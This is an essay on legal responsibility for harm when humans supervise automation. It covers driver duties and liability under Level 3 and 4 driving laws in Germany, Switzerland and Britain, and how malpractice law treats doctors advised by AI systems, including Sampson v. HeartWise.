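Most people accept that it is unfair to blame someone for failing to do something she could not have done. In 2014, before partial automation was common, the Munich philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin applied this principle to self-driving cars in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They asked whether the state may require the user to watch the road and intervene, and hold her responsible if she doesn't.

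Their answer depends on what the duty achieves. If self-driving cars reduced accidents by 15%, and watchful users lowered the death rate by another 15%, users would seem to have a moral obligation to watch. But the obligation would cover only dangers that a user could reasonably have anticipated and reacted to in time.

They doubted that people could do this once cars drove better than the average human. German cars had about one accident with injuries per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. A safer car might have one every 2 million. A person who drives 15,000 km a year would have to watch for more than 130 years, on average, to meet one such accident. She might also cause accidents by overriding a car that was about to do the right thing, in which case the duty could cause deaths.

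If it turned out that people typically can't prevent these accidents, blaming the user would be wrong as well as unhelpful. A court that holds a person responsible for a death through inattention tells the public that she could and should have prevented it, which is false if she never had a real chance. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call this a form of defamation, made worse by the state's authority. The legal philosophers Simester and von Hirsch argue that people have a moral right not to be falsely censured as criminals, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin extend this idea to harm caused by negligence.

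The numbers in this argument fit a nearly perfect car better than the cars people now supervise. A Level 2 driver may have to correct the steering several times on one trip, which gives her practice and regularly reminds her that the system is fallible. The experiments suggest that such a driver often has a real chance to prevent a crash if she is watching and has several seconds to react. She has almost no chance if the car gives her half a second's notice of a danger she couldn't otherwise see. The principle therefore has to be applied crash by crash, and the general claim that humans are bad supervisors isn't enough to excuse a particular driver.

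It also matters when a supervising driver lost the ability to act. McGee could not have braked while he was feeling around on the floor for his phone, but he could have left it there. He could have prevented the crash, so blaming him for it isn't defamation.

### She chose to use the car

Many of Robyn's critics replied that nobody has to switch the system on, that the manual explains the driver's duties, and that a driver who can no longer concentrate can pull over. The same reply can be made to Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who anticipate part of it. They accept that drivers may be responsible for their own alertness and that monitoring technology could help, but they doubt that the approach would work and leave the question to future evidence.

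The reply is convincing for tiredness that the driver can feel, but much less so for a wandering mind, which usually gives no warning. If the car detected the lapse and alerted her, she would then have a decision to make, so better monitoring makes it easier to blame drivers fairly.

Choosing to use the system is a weaker ground for blame. Regulators permit that choice, and most of the millions of people who make it never hurt anyone. If the choice itself deserved blame, they would all be equally guilty, and it would be odd to condemn only the one whose car failed near a pedestrian. Many of them also don't know how much automation will dull their attention. Vasquez, who supervised a car for a living, lacked the ordinary owner's freedom to switch the system off and drive herself.

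The choice can still justify asking users to pay. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin discuss a scheme in which all users of self-driving cars share the cost of crashes through a tax or mandatory insurance, perhaps based on how far they drive. Nobody would have to be found careless for victims to receive money, so nobody would be falsely accused.

Civil negligence falls somewhere between that scheme and a criminal conviction. It need not imply moral blame, as *Vaughan v. Menlove* illustrates, so a supervisor who was slower than a reasonable supervisor may have to pay damages without being falsely called blameworthy. But reasonable supervisors must be able to meet the standard of care. If it requires everyone to respond in one second, almost everyone found negligent under it will be wrongly judged slower than a reasonable supervisor.

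### The "awkward middle"

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman want legislatures to write such limits into law. Their 2023 paper, *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, covers cars in which a human and a machine share the driving. They expect that without a statute, courts would take years to settle who is liable and would reach different results in different states. They also fear that companies could use the complexity of shared driving to avoid liability, leaving victims uncompensated for behaviour that would clearly be negligent in a human driver.

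Koopman and Widen propose four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. In Center for Auto Safety's *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, they explain that supervisory mode covers every car that relies on a human to help the automation, which in practice means Levels 2 and 3 together. They consider the line between those levels arbitrary for consumers and regulators. Merging the levels makes the law simpler, but a driver needs the distinction to know whether she may read the news.

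Their later article, Widen and Koopman (2024), *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, contains a draft statute with two main parts. The first creates a "Computer Driver", a legal fiction that is negligent whenever it drives less carefully than an attentive and unimpaired human would in similar circumstances. Unlike the plaintiffs in Florida, the victim would not have to find a defect in the software or propose a better design. According to AutoVision News, Koopman has urged Congress to give computer drivers the same duty of care that human drivers owe to others on the road, and to hold manufacturers accountable when a computer driver breaches it.

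Under the second part, the human driver cannot have contributory negligence or comparative fault "as a matter of law" during a specified portion of the transition from computer to human. A jury could not assign her any fault for what she did or failed to do in that time, even if it thought she reacted badly.

Suppose a legislature set the protected period at eight seconds. A car that lets its driver read signals her to take over six seconds before it reaches a stalled lorry. She starts to brake after five seconds and hits it. Without the rule, a jury might give her part of the fault because the average driver responds in less than three seconds. With the rule, the jury could only ask whether an attentive human at the wheel would have avoided the lorry. If the signal had come 15 seconds before the car reached the lorry and she had done nothing, the jury could blame her even with the rule.

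The takeover studies can help to set the length of the period. A period of 2.7 seconds would protect the average driver only until she first touched the controls, and slower drivers would lose protection before they had touched them. About nine seconds would match the recommendations that Liang and colleagues collected. No reasonable period would cover the slowest drivers in every experiment, and each additional second would make the maker alone responsible for another 31 metres of travel at 70 mph.

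A fixed period stops makers from shifting the blame to the driver by having the car request a takeover at the last moment, as the two cars in the road tests did. But it could tempt makers to issue requests too early and too often, until drivers stop taking them seriously. It would also protect a driver who looked up after one second, saw the lorry and went back to her book, unless the statute made an exception. That drawback seems acceptable for a rule that drivers and insurers can understand, since few people would knowingly stay in the path of a crash just because they would not have to pay damages.

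The larger problem is that the most dangerous failures often come without any request to take over. McGee's car gave him no such request, and the simulated cars in Delft steered towards the motorcycle without an alert. A period that starts with the request does not help those drivers. Widen and Koopman's approach to supervised driving therefore also relies on effective driver monitoring and on a duty to intervene when the driver could reasonably be expected to know that she must. Courts would still have to decide what she should have noticed. Koopman suggests that a supervisor can fairly be asked to handle a limitation she understands, such as a car that never stops at traffic lights. If the car suddenly swerves faster than an ordinary driver could correct, he regards that as a design defect and would not blame her at all.

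The protected period concerns fault in civil cases, but a driver may have more to fear from criminal prosecution. In *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, Widen and Koopman (2023) describe a car that runs a red light and kills someone without issuing a takeover request. They argue that existing law does not properly settle who has committed a crime then. If a legislature accepts that a driver cannot fairly be expected to take over within a few seconds, it should also protect her from criminal conviction for those seconds, because a false accusation harms her more in a criminal court than in a civil one.

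## Germany, Switzerland and Britain: laws that let the driver look away

Germany has allowed drivers of Level 3 cars to take their eyes off the road since 2017, and Switzerland since 1 March 2025. Britain passed a similar law in 2024 but has not yet put it into practice for private drivers. All three laws reduce the driver's duty while the car drives itself but require her to take over when the car signals. They differ on what she must notice before the signal. Widen and Koopman recommend writing a fixed number of protected seconds into the statute, but none of the three laws does this.

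### What the car has to handle by itself

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which many national traffic laws follow, requires drivers to control their vehicles at all times. Since 2016 it has accepted automated systems that meet international technical standards or that the driver can override, according to the Swiss legal scholars Meyer and Zurkinden in *Fahrzeugautomatisierungsstufe 3* (2025).

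The main standard is UN Regulation 157, for cars that drive themselves on motorways. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h for cars that can change lanes by themselves to reach a safe place. When a car reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request and must keep driving safely until the driver takes over. If she hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car stops, either at the roadside or in its lane.

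When a danger appears too suddenly for the car to hand control to the driver, the car must brake or swerve by itself, according to the German government's review of its own law, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021). This relieves the driver of the task she is worst at, since people in experiments often needed several seconds just to regain control.

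### Germany: "ready to perceive"

Section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act lets the driver turn away from the traffic and the steering, but she must remain "wahrnehmungsbereit", or ready to perceive, so that she can resume control at any time. She must resume control when the system requests it, or when she recognises, or obvious circumstances should make her recognise, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist. A system designed for motorways, for example, is not meant for country roads.

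The driver must resume control "unverzüglich", which in German law means without culpable delay rather than instantly. The German government says each case must be judged individually. A driver is presumably not culpable for taking four seconds to look up and understand the traffic, but probably is if she finishes her email first.

The transport ministry's first draft demanded more, obliging the driver to notice technical faults and to step in when the car broke traffic rules. The government dropped both duties before the bill reached parliament. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) welcomed the change in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017). A driver can notice the car running a red light only if she is watching the road, so the first draft would have turned Level 3 back into Level 2.

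The driver's remaining duty covers the conditions for using the system, not every danger on the road. For example, the car should brake for stopped traffic, but the driver should notice and take over if the car has left the motorway with its motorway system still on.

German courts have had few chances to work out the details. According to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026), the authorities have approved only two Level 3 systems. Mercedes-Benz offered one for speeds up to 95 km/h and BMW one for up to 60 km/h, each for about €6,000 extra. Nobody has published how many they sold. In early 2026 both companies announced they were dropping Level 3 from their new models because it cost too much and too few customers wanted it.

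### Presumed fault and the car's own record

In Germany, the car's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable for harm the car causes in operation, so an injured person doesn't have to wait for the courts to define readiness. The only general defence is force majeure, which normally doesn't include software failure. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

The driver is liable as well, but only if she was at fault. The law presumes that she was unless she proves that she took the care the situation required. This presumption makes sense in an ordinary car, where the driver controls what happens, but in a Level 3 car, a driver who was lawfully reading may have to prove that nothing obvious should have made her look up. The presumption applies only to claims for damages, so a prosecutor would still have to prove her guilt.

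Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the car to record its position, when the system was driving, and any takeover request. If the record shows that the request came half a second before the crash, nobody can reasonably accuse the driver of responding late. But the record cannot show what she would have seen through the windscreen, so it is least useful in a dispute over whether obvious circumstances should have prompted her to take over, even though she may need evidence most in such a dispute.

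The consumer federation vzbv proposed constantly overwriting these data and keeping only the last ten seconds before an accident. It wanted an independent trustee to hold them, because a company could delay handing them over and the police should not be able to make a driver incriminate herself. The trustee is a good idea, but ten seconds is too short. A car under Regulation 157 may start to stop only ten seconds after asking the driver to take over, so the record of a crash during the stop might not include the request.

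The insurer can try to recover its money from the manufacturer. The Research Services of the German Bundestag report that such claims often fail, since software faults are hard to prove and outsiders have limited access to the data. A new EU directive on product liability may change this, because it treats software as a product and makes proof easier when a system is very complex. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it into national law.

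Germany also doubled the maximum that a keeper can owe under strict liability for automated driving, to €10 million for injuries. The higher cap is consistent with the government's promise that automation would make roads safer, although it looked contradictory to vzbv. A technology can cause fewer accidents and still occasionally cause a very large one, and the cap matters only then. The federation's stronger objection was that the bill raised the keeper's liability but not the manufacturer's. It wanted manufacturers to be strictly liable too, since they are the ones who can make the system safe.

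### Switzerland: a trap for drivers?

Before March 2025, Swiss buyers could register a Level 3 car but not use it as the advertisements suggested. The driver had to control the car constantly and keep hold of the steering wheel, so even playing imaginary drums at the wheel was illegal, as Meyer and Zurkinden point out.

The new rules let the driver hand over control while remaining ready to take it back. She must take it back as soon as the system prompts her to, or if she recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that she can no longer use the system safely and without disrupting traffic. Meyer and Zurkinden analysed the draft of this rule, but Article 23 of the final ordinance is essentially the same. Drivers who break it face punishment under the general penalty clause of the Road Traffic Act.

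The Swiss rule seems to demand more than the German one. A German driver has to notice when the conditions for intended use have ended, whereas a Swiss driver has to notice when use is no longer safe, and an unusual hazard can make it unsafe even on a road the system is meant for. The Swiss ordinance, *Automatisiertes Fahren*, requires the car to detect the weather, the time of day, the light, the road markings and the geographic area, so a Swiss driver can reasonably argue in her defence that she may leave these to the car.

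Meyer and Zurkinden ask whether Level 3 automation is a "Strafbarkeitsfalle", a trap that exposes drivers to criminal liability. They note that carmakers have advertised the automated car as an office, a cinema or a spa, and have chosen names such as Drive Pilot. This marketing adds to automation complacency. But misplaced trust does not excuse a driver who breaks her legal duties. At most it reduces the sentence. A judge in the canton of Bern was fairly lenient with a Tesla driver for this reason.

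The rules also don't specify what a driver may do while the car is driving. In its explanation of the draft, the government said drivers may not turn largely away from the traffic or do anything that involves picking things up, such as texting on a phone, because it considered the technology not yet good enough. It remains unclear whether they may read a newspaper or use a built-in screen. Courts will have to decide on each activity separately, and always after a crash. Meyer and Zurkinden fear that hindsight bias will then lead judges to treat a doubtful activity as forbidden.

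Two principles of criminal law should restrain the judges. One is that the state may punish only a person who could have acted differently. A driver who isn't paying attention can't recognise that she needs to intervene, so it is hard to blame her for missing a danger when the law allowed her to look away. The other is permitted risk, which means that an accident does not by itself turn a dangerous but legal activity, such as driving, into a crime. If the law also permits drivers to hand control to a machine, an accident that results should not by itself make that a crime either.

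Meyer and Zurkinden conclude that, even after the reform, drivers who lawfully use a Level 3 system face a criminal risk they can hardly foresee, especially when someone is hurt and a timely intervention could have prevented the injury. They hope legislators will give drivers and manufacturers clear instructions without neglecting the safety of others on the road.

They are right that the rule is too vague, but "trap" is too strong for some drivers. A driver who texts is ignoring an explicit official warning, although few drivers will have read it. The Tesla driver in Bern is a weak example, because Autopilot is only Level 2. Their warning about judges is a prediction, since they cite no conviction of a Level 3 driver.

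The argument is strongest for a driver who is reading on the built-in screen when a danger appears that she could see only through the windscreen. A court could protect her by asking what is obvious to a person who is allowed to look away, such as a siren, a violent jolt or a passenger's shout. That would remove most of the trap. But the wording does not clearly stop a court from asking instead what is obvious to somebody watching the road.

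### Britain: immunity until the car hands back control

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 stops prosecutors from charging the driver for the way the car drives itself, rather than specifying how alert she must be.

While an authorised self-driving feature is on, she is legally a "user-in-charge", meaning someone in the car who could control it but isn't doing so. The government may authorise such a feature only if the car can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. The Act also requires safety principles that aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

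A user-in-charge does not commit an offence that arises from how the car is driven, such as speeding or causing death by dangerous driving. A company, typically the manufacturer, takes responsibility for the car's driving and answers to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it was required to provide.

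The immunity doesn't cover duties unrelated to how the car drives, such as insuring it, keeping it roadworthy and making sure children wear seat belts. The user must still be sober and hold a licence. She can also be guilty of leaving the car parked illegally, and the immunity doesn't apply if she tampered with the car to make the system engage.

The immunity ends when she takes control. It also ends if the car issues a "transition demand", the British term for a takeover request, and she lets the transition period run out. From then on, she can face charges as the driver even if she hasn't touched the wheel. The Act does not set the length of this period, but it must be long enough for her to prepare and take over. The car must drive safely in the meantime and be able to handle the situation if she does nothing.

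The law commissions that designed the scheme decided that the user should have to respond only to a transition demand. British law therefore doesn't depend on what was obvious to the user. The drawback is that a user commits no driving offence if she sees the car heading for disaster and does nothing. This drawback seems small, because few people would do nothing in a car they are sitting in.

Another odd result is that a user who grabs the wheel after two seconds loses her immunity at once, while one who waits keeps it until the period ends. A court should take into account that the first user had only just taken over, but Widen and Koopman's proposal would protect her more reliably because it also covers what she does during the handover.

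The immunity applies to crimes and does not affect compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victims when a self-driving car causes an accident, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

Most of the 2024 Act depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. It brought forward only pilots of driverless taxi and bus services, to spring 2026, under a separate permit system. On this timetable, a private driver who answers email at the wheel in December 2026 still has no immunity.

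### One drive under three laws

Suppose a woman is travelling at 60 km/h in heavy motorway traffic on a dry day, answering email on the car's built-in screen. A burst pipe has flooded the road ahead. Other drivers slow down and switch on their hazard lights, but her car doesn't detect the water. Further on, spray blinds one of its sensors, and the car issues a takeover request. She finishes her email. After ten seconds the car begins to stop in its lane, and she takes the wheel a moment later.

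A crash could happen at any point. The table shows who would answer for it, assuming that the British Act is fully in force:

| Time of the crash | Germany | Switzerland | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the water, before any request | Keeper strictly liable; driver presumed at fault unless she proves due care | Keeper strictly liable; driver may be guilty if the danger was obvious | Insurer pays; driver immune |
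| 4 seconds after the request | Keeper strictly liable; driver at fault if her delay was culpable | Keeper strictly liable; driver probably in breach | Insurer pays; driver immune if the transition period is still running |
| 11 seconds after the request | Keeper strictly liable; driver almost certainly at fault | Keeper strictly liable; driver almost certainly in breach | Insurer pays; driver can face charges if the period has ended |

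If the car hits a motorcyclist in the water, the German driver can argue that the law requires the system itself to recognise when a human has to take over. The motorcyclist's lawyer would point to the hazard lights, which anybody who glanced up would have seen, but the law allowed the driver not to look. Being ready to perceive probably includes reacting to horns or a skid, but it is unclear whether it includes looking up from time to time.

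In Switzerland the driver could also be at fault for writing the email at all. If a court considered it too absorbing to be permitted, it would then have to decide whether a driver doing something permitted would have noticed the water in time. In Britain neither question arises, and an investigation would focus on why the car didn't detect the water.

Suppose instead that the car scrapes its neighbour four seconds after the request. The car is supposed to drive safely during the handover, so the manufacturer looks more at fault than she does. Four seconds is also not unusually slow in the takeover experiments. But she was still typing and had not started to take over. A German court could find her delay culpable but conclude that a faster driver would not have regained control in time. The Swiss wording, "as soon as" the system asks, allows her less delay.

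By the eleventh second, the driver has no good excuse for ignoring the request to take over. If a van runs into her slowing car, the van's driver may share the blame for following too closely, but she caused the stop by ignoring the request. In Britain, however, her immunity depends on the length of the transition period, which the Act doesn't specify. She has lost it if the period is ten seconds, but still has it if the period is twelve. Drivers will need to know how long they have, and a countdown on the screen would be a simple way to tell them.

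In all three countries, the motorcyclist can normally get compensation from an insurer without proving that the driver was careless. This removes the main reason for stretching the driver's duties, since the motorcyclist can still be paid if the driver is found to have done nothing wrong.

### Why the terms stayed open

In 2017 the German consumer federation vzbv complained that the German bill failed to define its key terms, including "unverzüglich" (without delay), "obvious circumstances" and "intended use". It argued that a driver who must constantly check whether the intended use has ended cannot really concentrate on anything else. In a survey for the federation, 27% of respondents wrongly believed that drivers could already turn away with an autopilot on. 39% expected that the planned law would still require them to monitor the system, while a third thought it would let them do anything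 except sleep or leave the seat.

The federation proposed that a takeover request should always count as timely if it came at least 40 seconds in advance. Shorter notice could be enough in some cases, such as in a car park. In 40 seconds, a car covers 667 metres at 60 km/h and more than 1.4 kilometres at 130 km/h. The 40-second rule is reasonable when the car's map shows that the motorway is about to end, but useless when a sensor fails without warning. It would also have left drivers and courts unsure whether 15 seconds was enough.

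Its other, better suggestion was that the law or its official explanation should give examples of what drivers may do, such as answering email and watching films, and what they may not do, such as sleeping. Such a list would have taken little effort to write and would address many of Meyer and Zurkinden's concerns.

The German government gave few reasons for leaving the terms open. It called a legal distinction between "highly" and "fully" automated driving neither necessary nor expedient. The consumer federation vzbv found that the official explanation of the other terms merely repeated them or used equally vague ones. In its 2021 review, the government relied on case-by-case judgment.

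A better defence of the law's vagueness than the government's is that any time limit written in 2017 would have been a guess. No Level 3 car was on German roads then, and by the time of the review nobody had even applied for approval of one. A limit that suits a traffic jam could also be wrong at 130 km/h. But this defence weakens as experience accumulates, and it doesn't explain why drivers should bear the uncertainty through a presumption of fault when the manufacturer knows far better what the car can do.

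Parliament fixed the bill's largest gap. The version that the federation criticised never mentioned that drivers could turn away, but the final law explicitly permits this in its first sentence on their duties. A 2026 amendment simplified "highly or fully automated" to "automated" and kept the duty to remain ready to perceive. The upper house approved the amendment on 8 May, according to the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026).

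### The technical supervisor of a driverless car

Germany defined the supervisor's duties more precisely for cars that need no driver. Since 2021 its law has allowed Level 4 vehicles, which can reach a safe stop without human help, to operate in approved areas. Each must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving or approve a manoeuvre. She doesn't steer the vehicle or have to watch it constantly.

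Section 1f of the Road Traffic Act lists what she has to do:

- When the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre that it cannot carry out on its own authority, she assesses it and approves it if it is safe.
- When the vehicle signals that she should switch off the automated driving, she does so without delay.
- She evaluates the vehicle's reports about its own condition and takes safety measures if necessary.
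- When the vehicle has put itself into a safe stop, she contacts the passengers immediately and takes any measures that traffic safety requires.

Most of these duties begin when the vehicle signals the supervisor. If a fallen tree blocks the road, for instance, the vehicle stops, suggests driving around it on the other side, and sends her the data she needs to decide. If she orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse and remain in a safe state, which protects others from a hasty decision.

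She is in a better legal position than a Level 3 driver because the law does not presume that she was at fault, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. A victim who sues her must prove that she negligently breached her duties. Victims can still bring a strict liability claim against the keeper, who must also maintain the vehicle and have it inspected each day before it sets out.

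This arrangement suits human abilities better than asking someone to be ready for anything obvious. A court can compare the time of a signal with the time of her response and examine the data she received, so it doesn't have to guess what she would have noticed on an uneventful road. But the list doesn't specify how many seconds she has to respond, or what happens if several vehicles signal at once. If an operator assigned her more vehicles than one person could handle, the operator would deserve most of the blame for a missed signal.

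The list also doesn't help when a vehicle fails without detecting the failure. A car that doesn't detect the water on the road sends no signal for its supervisor to answer. The law allows this gap because it relies on the vehicle to detect its own limits. That assumption has had little testing in regular service, since no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit in April 2026 and the existing projects were trials.

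## What the law asks of a doctor who is advised by an AI system

A doctor who reads an AI system's advice usually has minutes or days to consider it, and she can order another test or ask a colleague. A driver may have only two or three seconds to notice that her car is making a mistake, but she can see the lorry it has missed. The doctor may be unable to check the advice itself, because a warning can rest on a pattern that no human reader can see.

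Understanding why an AI system gave its advice matters less when the doctor can check the advice another way. If the system marks a possible tumour, a biopsy can show whether it is one, even if nobody understands why the system marked it. But if the system recommends one migraine drug over another, no test will show beforehand which would work better for the patient.

The doctor may not know what information the system used. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst* that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' group, warns of recommendations that seem plausible but rest on incomplete laboratory results or outdated diagnoses. Software that sorts patients by urgency can also misjudge a case before any doctor sees it.

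### Why ordinary care is the safe choice

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2024), in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*, apply American malpractice law to a hypothetical patient with chronic migraines. The standard drug has moderate side effects. A newer drug, approved for a different use in cancer patients, may work much better but can have severe side effects, so medical opinion is against using it for migraines. An AI system recommends one of the two, and the doctor follows or rejects the advice. For simplicity, they assume that one drug heals the patient and the other injures her.

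| The system's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard drug, right | Patient healed; no liability | Patient injured by new drug; **liability likely** |
| Standard drug, wrong | Patient injured; liability unlikely | Patient healed by new drug; no liability |
| New drug, right | Patient healed; no liability | Patient injured by standard drug; liability unlikely |
| New drug, wrong | Patient injured; **liability likely** | Patient healed by standard drug; no liability |

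The system's advice makes no difference to the doctor's liability. She is likely to be liable only if she prescribes the new drug and it injures the patient. Courts applying the customary standard compare her with other competent doctors, who would have prescribed the standard drug. If she does the same, she is probably not liable, even if the system correctly warned her against it.

The law gives a doctor a reason to ignore good advice from an AI system. Suppose the system recommends a new drug instead of ordinary care for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. If the doctor always follows the advice, she injures 20 patients, and all 20 have a good claim against her. If she always rejects it, she injures 80, but none of them has a good claim. Price, Gerke and Cohen conclude that the law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Using it this way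 can save time, but patients lose the benefit of advice that is better than ordinary care.

The customary standard has a purpose. Unusual treatments are often unusual because they are worse, and jurors can't easily tell which ones are better. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) points out that custom also makes verdicts more predictable and protects doctors from a judge's personal biases. The standard does the most harm when strong evidence supports the unusual advice and the profession has been slow to act on that evidence.

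Price, Gerke and Cohen think that two of the results could change. If following AI becomes accepted practice, a doctor who prescribed the new drug on wrong advice would be protected. They expect this change to come before the other, which would make a doctor liable for rejecting correct advice. Many American courts protect doctors who follow a "respectable minority" of their colleagues, even if that minority's practice is outdated. For some years, then, injured patients might have no claim against a doctor, whether she followed the system or ignored it.

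### Does a more accurate system oblige the doctor to defer?

Amelie Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that under English law a doctor is not obliged to use or follow an AI system just because it is more accurate on average. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did (*Bolam*, 1957) and whether that opinion has a logical basis (*Bolitho*, 1997). Berz thinks a doctor can reasonably reject a system that outperforms most of her colleagues, because the doctor lacks two pieces of information.

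The doctor doesn't know how often the system is wrong about patients like hers. Its developers may have trained it on a different population, and high average accuracy can hide poor results for minorities or people with rare diseases. Berz cites a study in which machine-learning models failed to detect up to two thirds of critical injuries. Doctors don't know the details of drug trials either, but they can rely on clear standards that every approved drug has met. Berz thinks regulatory approval of AI devices does not yet offer comparable assurance.

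The doctor also doesn't know whether the system is better than she is. Doctors differ widely in skill, so a system that beats the average doctor may not beat her.

Berz would therefore impose a duty to follow AI advice only if regulators have approved the system and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed it. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system gave this particular recommendation. If she then rejects it, she must explain why. She could answer that the patient differs from those the system was designed for, but a vague unease would not be enough.

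Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau took the opposite view in 2019. In a passage that Berz quotes, they predicted that once a machine is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, malpractice law will require its use in some areas of diagnosis. But they feared that doctors who always deferred to the machine would lose their skills, and that nobody could then correct a system whose performance declined as patients and treatments changed. Price, Gerke and Cohen consider such a requirement unlikely in the near future, because the respectable minority rule lets doctors continue to practise without AI.

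There is still a strong case for requiring deference. Under the Hand formula, consulting a system that the hospital has already bought is easy to justify because it adds very little burden. Hand's tugboat owners could not excuse their lack of radios by showing that other tugs had none. English courts have also been willing to question doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology when there was a small chance of serious harm. Doctors do not usually insist on explanations either, and they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

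Berz's point about individual skill is also weaker than it looks, because negligence law generally does not adjust the standard of care to each doctor's ability. The point loses more force as the gap between AI systems and doctors grows. Berz mentions MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved up to 85% of a set of difficult cases, more than four times the rate of experienced doctors. If the gap were that wide in practice, few doctors could plausibly claim to outperform the system. But these were case studies, so they do not resolve Berz's doubts about how such systems perform on a particular hospital's patients.

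Much of the disagreement depends on what deference means. Berz illustrates a common error with an example in which 1% of the women who come for a routine mammogram have breast cancer. The test detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, it flags nine of the ten who have cancer and 89 who don't, so only about 9% of the flagged women have cancer. A doctor is right to believe that a flagged patient is probably healthy. But if she sends the patient home without another test, she accepts a one in eleven chance of missing a cancer.

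The law can therefore require a doctor to investigate a warning without requiring her to believe it. Berz's demand for an explanation seems too strict when investigating is cheap and safe, because a doctor can order a second scan without knowing why the warning appeared. The demand makes more sense when the system recommends a risky drug, since the doctor can't test that advice before the patient bears the risk.

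A doctor can also be negligent by trusting a system too much. Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating because a tool has missed a brain tumour. If NICE had recommended the tool, the doctor would have a good initial defence. The defence would weaken if the patient fell outside the tool's intended use or if her symptoms pointed to a tumour anyway. Berz thinks the doctor may have to confirm the tool's result by conventional means when an error could be fatal and the tool gives no discernible reason for the result.

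### How AI could become part of the standard of care

Price, Gerke and Cohen expect AI to enter the standard of care one application at a time. A hospital might have to use AI for mammograms years before anyone expects it to do so for migraines. Professional guidelines and approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, would count in favour of a tool. But under the customary standard, what competent doctors do is still the decisive evidence.

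The American Law Institute's 2024 restatement of malpractice law could speed this up, because it lets juries override outdated medical custom. In the migraine example, a patient injured by the standard drug could argue that good evidence already favoured the new one. A doctor who had prescribed the new drug could defend herself with the same kind of evidence, even if few of her colleagues had done the same. Doctors would therefore have less legal reason to keep to customary care. How soon this happens depends on how quickly the states adopt the restatement.

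Even under the restatement, a patient would probably need more than proof that the system had been right. David Simon, a law professor quoted in Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), doubts that courts will accept an AI output as proof of what the doctor should have done unless the AI has become the standard of care. His doubt is sensible, because a single correct warning doesn't show whether doctors had good reason to trust the system. The system's record on similar patients, as known at the time, would be much better evidence.

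The standard also depends on available resources. A rural clinic that can't afford a tool is not necessarily negligent for lacking it, though Medical Economics notes that courts could treat small practices unfairly if they took the equipment of large health systems as the norm.

### *Sampson v. HeartWise*

Courts have had little opportunity to apply any of this. In October 2025 an executive at The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that no documented American malpractice case had yet centred on AI. A 2026 overview by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, still found little case law on who owes what to a patient harmed by an AI tool. The decision commentators cite most concerns much simpler software.

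In August 2015, Josh Sampson, aged 29, visited Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether anyone else had it. The clinic offered up to 31 tests under a screening program licensed from a company called HeartWise. It sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose staff entered them into software that used fixed rules to label each result normal or abnormal.

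Sampson's heart ultrasound was reported as normal. His mother said a nurse practitioner had essentially given him a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later from an irregular heartbeat caused by an inherited disease of the heart muscle. One of the two doctors who owned the clinic testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its doctors. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), the Supreme Court of Alabama rejected her negligence claim against HeartWise. Under the licence, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", so the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, making diagnoses and referring patients to specialists.

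Bettelheim and Owens report that the developer escaped liability because of the licence, but that is only part of the explanation. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for the accuracy of its software's rules. Sampson's widow neither alleged nor offered evidence of a mistake in either. Her own cardiologist said the program suited people in their fifties, and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29. A patient who could prove that the software had mislabelled a result would have a much better case against the developer, even with the same licence.

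The court also revived the widow's fraud claim over HeartWise's marketing. A company brochure said the assessment eliminated "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", but HeartWise told the court that it offered only screening, not diagnosis. Tesla had a similar problem in Florida, where its advertising suggested a more capable car than its manual described.

The Supreme Court sent the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors back to the lower court. The defendants had not asked for judgment on those claims, so the lower court should not have dismissed them. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the doctors had been negligent.

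Developers of newer systems should be careful about relying on this decision, because a doctor could have checked HeartWise's "normal" label by looking at the images. If a system uses patterns that no doctor can see, a licence that gives the doctor authority over the final decision can't give her the ability to make a better one.

### Who would answer under the new rules

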